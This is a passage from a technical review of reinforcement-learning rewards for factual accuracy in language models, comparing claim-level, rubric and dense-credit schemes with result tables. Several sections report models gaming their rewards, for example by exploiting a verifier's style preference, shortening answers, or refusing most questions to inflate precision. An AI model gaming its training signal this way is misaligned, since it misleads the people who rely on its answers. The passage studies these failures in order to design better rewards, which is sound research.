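| Lenient, 10 claims | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Lenient, 40 claims | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Strict, 10 claims | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Strict, 40 claims | 0.00 | 0.16 |

With a lenient verifier and short responses, the all-or-nothing reward and the precision ratio are about equally good. In the other three cases, the precision ratio is better because one false rejection lowers its score by only 1/n.

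Thresholding also makes rewards noisier for responses near the threshold, while removing nearly all the noise for responses far from it. Suppose a trainer sets the reward to 1 if the precision ratio is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. With the strict verifier, B's ratio averages 0.505, so B passes about 60% of the time. The ratio varied by only 0.06 from one scoring to the next, but the thresholded reward switches between 0 and 1.

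In ablations of Binary RAR, neither the binary score nor the whole-response verifier worked as well alone as the two did together. Thresholding VeriScore at 0.5 made the reward binary, but left it sensitive to the style of the response and lowered utility. Asking the Binary RAR verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. The earlier experiment with less relevant statements showed that counting only contradictions didn't fix the continuous VeriScore reward either.

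None of these experiments added known errors to the verdicts, and the researchers did not report how often the verifier rejects a flawless response of a given length. If the verifier reads the whole response once and its false-alarm rate is roughly the same at any length, errors would not accumulate as they do over separate claims. That would explain the method's results better than the binary scale does, but it remains untested.

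### Five rewards and a rubric for each question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), largely the same group that proposed the strict rule in 2025, tried to repair it in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half with a source document and half from real conversations.

The grounding score, G, is 1 if a judge model labels no sentence unsupported or contradictory, and 0 otherwise. The judge labels whole sentences, so a sentence with three claims gets one verdict. When the prompt includes a document, the judge must mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt supports it. Without a document, the judge may rely on its own knowledge of the world.

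The new part is a rubric for each question, a list of up to 25 points that a rich answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and GPT-OSS-120B merges the two, marking every point as required or optional. If the answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage C is

- 0.8 × r/R, as long as some required point is missing;
- 0.8 + 0.2 × o/O, once it covers every required point (0.8 if the rubric has no optional points).

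Repeating a fact or adding an irrelevant one leaves C unchanged. The researchers compared five rewards.

| Name | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fact-only | G |
| Fact-proxy | G + 0.1 × log(1+F) + 0.1 × w |
| Fact-rubric | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C |
| Fact-rubric-rel | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × w |
| Rubric-only | C |

F is the number of supported sentences, and w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Fact-proxy reuses the log-count bonus and the pairwise term from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* but replaces the precision ratio with G.

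Adding a sentence never raises the expected reward under fact-only, but it can under fact-rubric if the sentence covers a required point. If a rubric has ten required points, covering one more adds 0.04 to the reward. Let g be the probability that the rest of the answer is fully grounded, and f the probability that the judge accepts the new sentence. The expected change in reward is 0.04 − 0.5 × g × (1 − f), which is positive if f is above 1 − 0.08/g. An answer with g = 0.4 should include the sentence if its chance of acceptance is above 80%. At g = 0.2 the threshold is 60%, and when g is below 0.08, attempting a required point always raises the expected reward. The rubric therefore gives a reason to include required content, but it also encourages guessing in answers that probably aren't fully grounded anyway.

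### What the five rewards did

The results are averages over two judge models and four sets of prompts. Grounding is the share of answers with G = 1, and claims is the number of factual sentences per answer. The last two columns measure skills outside the training goal. CL-bench checks answers against task-specific checklists, and the creative-writing column is the share of comparisons won against a fixed model's answers.

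| Model and reward | Claims | Grounding | Coverage | Creative writing | CL-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 16.0 | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.126 |
| Fact-only | 11.7 | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Fact-proxy | 19.9 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Fact-rubric | 23.0 | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| Fact-rubric-rel | 24.9 | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.292 | 0.136 |
| Rubric-only | 36.0 | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.376 | 0.159 |
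| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 19.4 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Fact-only | 8.6 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Fact-proxy | 8.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Fact-rubric | 17.3 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Fact-rubric-rel | 17.8 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 0.058 | 0.095 |
| Rubric-only | 34.5 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.092 |

The fact-only reward nearly doubled grounding on Qwen3-4B but reduced both coverage and the number of claims. In early DeepSeek runs with this reward, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers then set a fixed penalty of −0.2 for answers too short to judge, so that a trivial answer scores lower than a long one that fails.

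The ranking of the rewards reverses on tests outside the training goal. Fact-only and fact-proxy cut DeepSeek's CL-bench score by more than half, while rubric-only gave Qwen3-4B its best results on both of these tests. Only fact-rubric-rel improved both models over their untrained versions in grounding and on both outside tests.

Answer length probably explains some of the reversal. Across the six Qwen rows, the creative-writing win rate closely tracks the number of claims, and judge models tend to favor longer answers. CL-bench also scores answers by checklist, much as the rubric reward does, so it favors a model trained on rubrics.

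The DeepSeek rows are less reliable than the Qwen rows. The paper's separate results for each prompt set imply that the summary swaps fact-only and fact-proxy, and that the grounding score for fact-rubric-rel should be about 0.45 instead of 0.38. These corrections don't change the order of the other rewards.

The separate results also change the meaning of the drop in coverage. The next table compares the untrained Qwen3-4B with the fact-only version.

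| Prompt set | Grounding | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 0.44 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 9.5 → 4.6 |
| LongFact | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 23.1 → 20.1 |
| Biographies, no source text | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.04 | 15.4 → 8.1 |
| Biographies, with source text | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 15.9 → 14.2 |

About 70% of the fall in average coverage comes from biographies without a source text. All five trained versions of Qwen3-4B dropped to between 0.04 and 0.05 on that set, including the one trained only on coverage, so the grounding reward can't be the cause. The untrained model scored 0.39, which looks out of line with every other result on the set, and the researchers may have scored it under different conditions. Without this set, average coverage falls from 0.48 to 0.43, and all of that drop comes from FACTS Grounding.

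Shorter answers explain a good part of the gain on FACTS Grounding. If sentences failed independently, cutting answers from 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6 would have raised grounding from 0.44 to about 0.67 even with no improvement in per-sentence accuracy.

### Why one model kept its correct claims

Binary RAR left the number of correct claims in biographies almost unchanged, while the stricter rewards removed content. Much of this difference comes from the kind of prompt. The table shows claims per response before and after all-or-nothing training. The strict rule is the 2025 reward with summarised reasoning, and its counts are calculated from the published claim accuracy and number of claims.

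| Training and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Strict rule, Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Strict rule, Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Strict rule, Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, the model kept its supported claims in this run even under the strict rule. About 70% of the untrained models' biography claims were unsupported, so a model could greatly improve its chance of passing by dropping only doubtful ones. On LongFact and FACTS Grounding, most claims were already supported. To pass more often, the model had to drop claims that were probably true, and it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one. The biography result isn't stable, though. When the judge ignored the reasoning, the same model's supported claims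 fell from 4.8 to 2.7.

The second difference is the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues removed in 2025 and don't include in the training settings they list for 2026. In Binary RAR's ablation, a weak penalty was enough to produce short, empty answers, so this difference matters whatever the prompts are.

The treatment of missing evidence probably matters too, but nobody has varied it while keeping the penalty and the binary scale fixed. The closest comparison comes from the 2026 fact-only reward. On FACTS Grounding, where the judge failed any sentence without a supporting excerpt, Qwen3-4B lost half its claims. On LongFact, where the judge could accept a sentence based on its own knowledge, the model kept 87% of its claims, and its coverage did not fall.

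## Credit for each claim separately

Every rule so far reduces the verdicts on a response to one number, so true claims are penalized along with the false ones in the same response. An all-or-nothing reward is the extreme case. In a group of eight responses with 40 claims each, the verifier produces 320 verdicts, but GRPO computes only eight advantages. Because these sum to zero, only seven are independent.

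Dense credit gives the tokens of each claim their own training signal. FactAlign applied this idea offline with sentence-level labels, and several online methods now apply it to sentences, claims or single tokens.

### What one shared number costs

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt give the right year for an event and half give a wrong one. With a shared reward, the model can learn which year to prefer only if responses with the right year score higher on average. Under the precision ratio, getting the year right raises the expected reward by J/n. The other claims add noise because their truth and their verdicts vary between responses. If the verifier accepts each of them with probability s, the standard deviation of the ratio is about √(s(1 − s)/n). The difference in expected reward shrinks as 1/n, but the noise shrinks only as 1/√n, so the number of responses needed to detect the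 difference grows in proportion to n.

With separate credit, the tokens that state the year receive the verdict on the year as their reward. The average reward differs by J between a true year and a false one, and the only noise comes from that verdict, so neither the difference nor the noise depends on n.

To put numbers on this, require that the expected difference between the two halves be twice its standard deviation. The number of responses needed is then

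N = 8[2(n − 1)w + a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/J²,

where w = s(1 − s) is the variance that each of the other claims contributes. Separate credit gives the same formula with n = 1. The table assumes that 80% of the other claims are true and that all errors are independent.

| Credit | Claims per response | Perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared precision ratio | 10 | 23 | 88 | 55 |
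| Shared precision ratio | 40 | 100 | 367 | 223 |
| Separate | any number | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Correlated errors widen the gap. For long responses, they stop the noise in the ratio from shrinking while the signal still falls as 1/n, so N grows with the square of n. Separate credit is unaffected because the calculation uses one verdict per response.

These figures overstate the benefit when the sampled responses are nearly identical apart from the year, since the other claims then add little noise. A model also rarely writes the same claim hundreds of times in training. Much of what it learns is probably habits that recur across prompts, such as giving an exact year when it is unsure.

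### Where a wrong verdict lands

Under the precision ratio, one false rejection lowers B's reward by 1/40, and that lower reward applies to all 40 claims. If each accepted claim gets +1 and each rejected one −1, only the rejected true claim is penalized. The strict verifier gives 30% of true claims the wrong sign, but the average reward over many responses still has the correct sign with either verifier. A true claim averages +0.4 and a false one −0.9 with the strict verifier, compared with +0.9 and −0.4 with the lenient one.

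Repetition doesn't correct the mistakes that a verifier makes every time, and separate credit makes the model learn them faster, just as it does with correct verdicts. If the verifier never finds evidence for a true claim, separate credit teaches the model to drop that claim within a handful of responses, whereas the shared reward might need hundreds.

### The separate signals still add up

Rewarding each claim separately still aggregates the claim rewards by summing them, because a policy-gradient algorithm maximises the expected total of the rewards that a response collects. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a trainer can leave those out of the token's weight. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the proof that this changes the variance of the update but not its expected direction.

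Each claim earns a credit of x − t, where x is 1 if the verifier accepts the claim and 0 otherwise, and t is an offset the trainer chooses. The total for a response is then S − tn. The table gives the expected totals for the example pair.

| Offset t | Credit if accepted | Credit if rejected | Strict: A | Strict: B | Lenient: A | Lenient: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 6.35 | 20.2 | 8.85 | 30.2 |
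| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.2 | 3.85 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −3.65 | −19.8 | −1.15 | −9.8 |

With t = 0 the total is the supported count, so every extra claim raises the expected total. With t = 1 the trainer only penalises, so the best response is empty. With t = 0.5 the total is half the net count. Each increase of 0.1 in t lowers A's total by one point and B's by four. This is the same length term as in the counts, but here the trainer controls it. If t equals the average acceptance rate in the group, the expected credit of a claim is J(q − p), where q is the claim's chance of being true and p is the average of that chance over the group. This is the precision ratio's break-even rule without the division by n.

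Dropping earlier rewards also leaves much of the noise in place, especially for early claims. The first claim in a 40-claim response is still credited with the verdicts on the 39 claims after it, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about as poor as under a shared reward. The figure of five responses in the earlier table applies only if the trainer also excludes most later verdicts.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, does this in part. It trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward still to come, and usually gives less weight to prediction errors that come later. If the weight falls by 5% per token and each claim has 15 tokens, the verdict on the next claim counts 46% and the verdict four claims later about 5%. Other methods skip the value model and use the verdict itself as the advantage. Either way, if a response confuses two people with similar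 names in its first sentence and then describes the wrong one, the first sentence is penalized little or not at all for the later errors.

### Rewards for sentences in fine-grained RLHF

Researchers were crediting parts of an answer separately before they used claim-level checkers in training. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark errors in answers to ambiguous factual questions that came with source passages. The errors were irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, incorrect or unverifiable facts, and information missing from the answer as a whole. The annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers gave a factual reward for each sentence.

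They trained one reward model for each type of error and then trained the language model with PPO. Each reward model's score for a segment goes to the segment's last token. Apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the response collects

the sum, over error types k and segments j, of w_k × R_k(j),

where R_k(j) is the score of segment j and w_k is the weight of that type of error. Nothing divides this sum by the number of segments, so the size of the scores determines the effect on length. In the paper's illustration, a relevant sentence earns 0.3 for relevance, plus or minus 0.5 for factuality. With those values, another relevant sentence raises the expected total if the reward model is more than 20% likely to judge it factual.

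In the paper's cleanest test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, using an automatic toxicity score. One version received a single reward for the whole text at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence had changed the score. These changes add up to the final score apart from a constant, so the two versions had the same objective and differed only in how the reward was divided across the text. The most toxic of four samples scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, averaged over three runs. The text also stayed more fluent with sentence rewards.

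A factuality trainer could likewise credit each claim with the change it makes in the running precision ratio. The kth claim would receive (x − previous ratio)/k, and the credits would add up to S/n. This would keep the incentives of the precision ratio, but late claims in a long answer would get very little credit. The methods below use other schemes.

Fine-grained rewards beat ordinary preference training in every error category on the factual questions. That comparison changed both the kind of feedback and its density, so it is weaker evidence than the toxicity test about where to assign credit.

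### Rewards for statements in RLFH

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, moved from sentences to extracted claims. Their method, RLFH, uses the model in training as its own checker:

1. The model splits its response into sentences and extracts the factual statements in each.
2. It compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia text and labels it correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.
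3. Correct statements earn a positive reward, and false or unverifiable ones a negative reward. A weight based on the informativeness rating scales both.
4. A string-matching step finds the statement in the response, and the token where the statement ends receives the reward.

Each sentence also earns a bonus of β·log(μ + the sum of its informativeness ratings), with a floor that penalises uninformative sentences. The logarithm gives diminishing returns only within a sentence. With β and μ both set to 1 for illustration, two statements rated 3 earn 1.95 in one sentence and 2.77 in two. The bonus therefore grows in proportion to the number of sentences, and only the penalties for unsupported statements discourage padding.

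Wen and colleagues compared statement-level credit with a version that adds up all the feedback into one value for the response. Both versions use the same judgements, so the comparison shows the effect of where credit is placed. The FActScore column averages three test sets, and the last three columns cover biographies.

| Model and credit | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Prompts answered |
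|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.638 | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% |
| one value per response | 0.651 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 65% |
| per statement | 0.668 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.639 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 84% |
| one value per response | 0.647 | 15.9 | 9.3 | 88% |
| per statement | 0.686 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% |

Statement-level credit gave a higher FActScore than the single value with both models, by 1.7 and 3.9 points. FActScore here is plain precision, and the table has no confidence intervals. With Qwen, part of the gain came from answering fewer prompts and stating fewer correct facts. With Llama, statement-level credit kept more correct facts than the single value did, but also more incorrect ones.

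The choice of judge had a larger effect on length. Under the same reward formula, Llama wrote 17.3 correct and 11.0 incorrect facts per biography when it judged itself, and 5.7 correct and 2.6 incorrect when DeepSeek-V2-Lite judged it. A reward that sums positive and negative credits would produce this shift if the judges differ in how readily they accept claims, but Wen and colleagues did not report the judges' error rates. They warn that a model judging itself could approve its own errors.

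### Changing the sign of the advantage in FSPO

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) add dense credit to GRPO. They found that models tuned for long reasoning made more factual errors on three benchmarks than their ordinary counterparts. On 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, most of R1's errors came from wrong reasoning steps. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), therefore checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise.

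The reward for the response is 1 for a correct final answer, plus the average of the sentence scores. GRPO turns this into a standardised advantage A_i, and FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence:

- tokens in an entailed sentence get +|A_i|;
- tokens in a contradicted sentence get −|A_i|;
- tokens in a neutral sentence keep A_i.

Suppose A and B are the whole group, each claim is one sentence, the evidence contradicts every false claim, and both final answers are right. After standardisation, A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. FSPO then gives +1 to 28 of B's claims and −1 to the other 12, so B's total is +16, while A's is +8. These totals equal the net count and rank B first, although the reward behind them is an average that ranks A first. GRPO's usual objective also divides each response's update by its length. If all claims are equally long, this turns the totals into 0.4 for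 B and 0.8 for A, so dividing by length reverses the order again and makes A move the model more than B.

FSPO fixes the direction of the credit but takes its size from the response-level reward. A clearly false sentence gets a strong penalty in a response far from the group's mean and almost none in an average response. Short responses have the noisiest averages, so they will often supply the largest credits. Li and Ng argue that any response with an entailed or contradicted sentence yields a non-zero gradient. But under their rule, every token's credit is zero when A_i is zero, which happens when all responses in a group earn the same reward.

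### Balanced credit in BALTO

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates credit entirely from the response-level reward. Its pilot used FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must agree with a supplied document. In answers by Qwen3-8B, an average of 2.77% of a response's tokens were hallucinated, meaning they contradicted the document or were unsupported by it. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled responses contained at least one response with a hallucination. An all-or-nothing reward would penalise many responses in which almost every token was free of hallucination.

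BALTO uses one call to a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to extract the claims, compare them with the document and quote the smallest piece of text that makes each rejected claim wrong. In a sentence that gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, this is the percentage alone. Let N− be the number of tokens in such pieces and N+ the number of tokens in accepted claims. The credit is

- −1 for each wrong token;
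- N−/N+ for each token in an accepted claim;
- 0 for all other tokens, including the correct words around a wrong piece.

The credits in a response add up to zero, unless the verifier accepts none of its claims, in which case only the penalties apply. A response with no rejected claims gets no credit, so the model gains nothing by padding an accurate answer with safe statements. The calculation doesn't use the other responses in the group.

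Because its credits sum to zero, BALTO's rule resembles the precision ratio. Suppose every claim has the same number of tokens and every wrong piece has k tokens. A rejected claim then receives −k, and an accepted one receives k(n − S)/S. With those amounts held fixed, a claim's expected credit is positive exactly when its chance of acceptance is above S/n, the precision ratio's break-even point. Uniform verdict errors cancel as they do in the precision ratio, and a well-informed model still gains by leaving out claims that are less certain than its average. Unlike in the precision ratio, noise in other claims' verdicts affects a claim's credit only through the ratio N−/N+.

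Li and colleagues tested other amounts of positive credit with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. Faithfulness is the share of responses without a hallucination, and informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as a reference response from the untrained model. The break-even column is for a response with 90% of its claims accepted, ten tokens per claim and two tokens per wrong piece.

| Credit for each token in an accepted claim | Break-even chance of acceptance | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
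|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalties only) | no claim pays | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| half of N−/N+ | 0.95 | 87.5% | 43.4% |
| N−/N+ | 0.90 | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| twice N−/N+ | 0.82 | 90.2% | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 49.6% | 77.4% |

Informativeness mostly rises as the break-even point falls, with penalties alone producing the least detail and a fixed credit of 1 the most. The break-even point does not explain why penalties alone also lowered faithfulness relative to balanced credit, or why doubling the balanced credit slightly reduced informativeness. Penalising an entire rejected claim instead of just the wrong piece cut faithfulness to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8%.

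Rewarding each accepted claim can encourage repetition, just as rewarding the number of supported claims can. In *Beyond Saying Less*, a study of image descriptions, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each part of a sentence credit for objects it mentions for the first time, a separate credit for repeated ones, a penalty for any object that is not in the image, and a penalty for mentioning no object at all. They had labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 training images, so the checker only has to look up each object. On a standard image set, the model scored 73.2 before training on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. GRPO with shared advantages lowered the score to 66.5, while separate credit raised it to 79.6. An open-ended biography has no fixed list of things to mention, so its claims can't be checked with this kind of lookup.

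### What the variance theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates can have lower variance than GRPO's. Each token in a response of T tokens contributes a gradient, the direction that would make that token more likely. They assume that, with the reward and token labels fixed, all token gradients have the same covariance matrix up to a correlation factor, and that the average correlation between tokens is not negative. If σ² is the variance of one token's gradient, GRPO's update has a variance of at least Tσ², and BALTO's has a variance of at most 4E[(N−)²]σ². BALTO's variance is therefore lower whenever 4E[(N−)²] is below T.

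As Li and colleagues point out, a small share of wrong tokens is not enough to meet the condition. For a fixed number of wrong tokens, N− must be below √T/2. If exactly 2.77% of the tokens are wrong, the rate in the pilot, only responses shorter than about 326 tokens meet this limit. BALTO may still be less noisy in longer responses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also doesn't bound the variation caused by wrong verdicts, which is the noise that matters most for factuality rewards. That variation falls into a separate term because the theorem holds the labels fixed. The theorem covers the raw sums of gradients, before both methods divide by length and limit the size of updates in training.

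In training on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with supplied documents, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the response-level methods. Smaller gradients are expected because BALTO gives most tokens zero or near-zero credit, and gradient size alone doesn't measure noise relative to signal.

### What one false refutation does

Suppose response A has ten tokens per claim and two tokens in each wrong piece. With correct verdicts, the two wrong tokens get −1 each and the 90 tokens of the nine true claims get 2/90, or 0.022, each, so each true claim gets 0.22 in total. If the verifier mistakenly rejects one of the true claims and marks two of its tokens, that claim drops from +0.22 to −2 and each of the other eight rises from 0.22 to 0.50, so their combined gain equals the rejected claim's loss.

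The effect is stronger in a fully correct response, because correct verdicts would give it no credit. A single false refutation then supplies the whole signal, which is wrong. With the strict verifier, a correct ten-claim response avoids any false refutation only 3% of the time. If the verifier instead supports A's one false claim, the response gets no credit and the error goes uncorrected.

The penalties also fall on particular tokens. Suppose that whenever the verifier rejects a claim, it marks the same two tokens, such as a date. Under the strict verifier, B has about 20 accepted and 20 rejected claims, so tokens in accepted claims get about 0.20. A date that the model knows for certain then gets an average credit of 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3, or −0.16 per token, while the words around it get +0.14. Training would push the model to write the same sentence with a vaguer ending. In a response with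 90% of its claims accepted, a date the model knows for certain has a positive average credit only if b is below about 2%.

The noise experiments on BALTO support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get a combined score. With the ordinary labels, this score was 53.6 on FinLLM-Eval. It fell to 48.7 when they removed 20% of the labels from hallucinated tokens, and to 33.2 when they marked 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated. Much of the difference arises because faithful tokens far outnumber hallucinated ones. If faithful tokens make up half of a response, the second change wrongly penalises 10% of its tokens, compared with the 2.77% that should be penalised. Even with this noise, training raised faithfulness from 34.6% to 76.5%. However, the flips were random, so repetition could average them out.

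### Results with a supplied document

The table compares four methods on Qwen3-8B. All use the same model as the checker. FSPO here starts from the share of faithful claims as its reward. One GRPO version uses an all-or-nothing reward, and the other uses the share of faithful claims.

| Method | RAGTruth: faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined | FinLLM-Eval: faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
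|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 89.8 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of faithful claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness and combined score of the trained models on both sets, on a third set of questions with conflicting evidence, and with Qwen3-4B. On RAGTruth, it led plain GRPO rewarded with the share of faithful claims by only 2.1 points. FSPO kept the most claims and removed the fewest errors. This would be expected from the net count implicit in its credits, which rewards any sentence the evidence is more likely to support than to contradict.

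The informativeness measure needs careful interpretation because it compares each response with one fixed answer from the untrained model. A second sample from the untrained model would match or exceed that answer's claim count only somewhat more than half the time, so a score of 57.9% may mean no loss of detail. The untrained model's combined score is inflated because it assumes an informativeness of 100%. In pairwise comparisons, a judge model mostly preferred BALTO's answers, but with Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval it preferred plain GRPO's answers 57.7% of the time.

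BALTO checks claims against a document that comes with the prompt. This is easier than checking them on the open web, where searches can fail and the checker can confuse people or things that share a name. Human annotators reviewed 90 samples and found that the checker caught 92.4% of hallucinated claims and that 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. The 92.4% recall implies a false-support rate of about 0.08. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, the 81.3% precision implies a false-refute rate of about 0.02, whereas the audit of VeriScore on web searches implied rates between 0.15 and 0.40. Li and colleagues describe how to add retrieval when no document is available, but they have not tested it, so nobody knows whether balanced credit still works at the higher error rate.

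### Whether dense credit earns its cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,668 training runs on six small models and concluded that the dense rewards they tested were not worth their tokens. The tasks were math problems with a single checkable answer, and the experiments involved no claims or factual verdicts.

In mathematics, the trainer gets no verdict on intermediate steps and has to estimate how good each one was. The main method cuts each solution at five points, samples up to four continuations from each point and measures the share that reach the right answer. A segment's credit is the change in that share from its start to its end. With four continuations per point, the continuations account for 91% of all generated tokens.

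Whether the dense reward beats plain GRPO depends on whether they are compared at equal updates, generated tokens or training time. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. With the same number of generated tokens, it trailed by 14.3 points, having made 50 updates to plain GRPO's 584. With the same training time, it trailed by 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

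This overhead hardly applies to factuality rewards, because the trainer already has the verdicts. Asking the checker to quote the wrong pieces as well made BALTO's detection step 3% slower, which Li and colleagues estimate as about 1% of the time of a training step. A closer match is the low-compute variant that Singh and colleagues tested, in which a small regression on the model's internal states predicts the chance of success at each point. At equal tokens, one form ended 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO and the other showed no gain. At equal training time, both were slightly behind.

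Even credit that is easy to compute and goes to the right parts of a response may therefore add little when each response already gets an accurate verdict on a short answer. The signal-to-noise calculation predicts larger gains for long answers with many verdicts, but it assumes that the trainer can observe the quality of each part directly.

Singh and colleagues also found that a dense reward can pass a check on its gradient and still fail in training. The continuation method's update pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update (cosine similarity 0.84). Yet in one set of runs, adding the reward with a small weight made no measurable difference, and a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The alignment stayed high while accuracy fell and the model's outputs became more random, which suggests that training pushed too hard on the dense term. BALTO's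 variance theorem and smaller gradients are similar evidence, so they cannot replace a training comparison either.

In the same work, plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate recovered nearly all of the gain from another intervention, which chooses the prompts to train on. Li and colleagues report one learning rate for their training runs, although the gradients of BALTO and the response-level methods differ in size by about a factor of ten. A retuned GRPO baseline could narrow BALTO's lead, most easily on RAGTruth, where the lead is two points.

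## Independent comparisons of policies trained on these rewards

Most results so far come from the teams that designed the rewards, each using its own model, prompts and checker. Amatya and colleagues removed many of these differences by retraining five published methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scoring them all with the same VeriScore set-up.

Three of the methods, *FLAME*, FactAlign and FactGRPO, score extracted claims. *FLAME* uses precision rankings, and FactAlign uses F1-at-100 labels. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the three-part reward of Chen and colleagues. Its released configuration sets the weight of the detail bonus to zero, so the reproduction gives little evidence about that bonus. The other two methods, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards designed for short questions.

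### Repeating each method in its own set-up

Amatya and colleagues first ran each method as closely to its paper as they could. None reproduced in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAME*, FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| *FLAME*, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1-at-100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted short questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
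| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO, precision on general instructions | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| FAITH, average precision gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

*FLAME* scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary preference training, about half the published margin of 5.6. Ordinary preference training lowered the score from 53.9 to 51.6, and *FLAME*'s factuality-aware version lowered it from 54.6 to 54.2, so ranking pairs by precision mainly limited the drop.

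KnowRL's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the released model attempted far fewer of them. It refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine out of 449 attempts to two out of 35. Any ratio that excludes refusals has this weakness.

FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points of F1-at-100. Its answers stayed at about 46 claims, but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. When answers have so few claims, almost any addition raises F1-at-100, so the improved accuracy probably comes from the sentence-level labels. The retrained version used a smaller model and left out the general preference data. Its answers shrank from 705 to 593 words but contained more claims per 100 words (10.0 instead of 7.7), and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

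### Five methods on one benchmark

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues used every method to train a rank-32 adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The tables give averages per response. The last three columns count only supported claims that a language model also judged relevant to the prompt.

| Biographies (490 prompts) | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported and relevant | Precision, filtered | F1-at-20, filtered |
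|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
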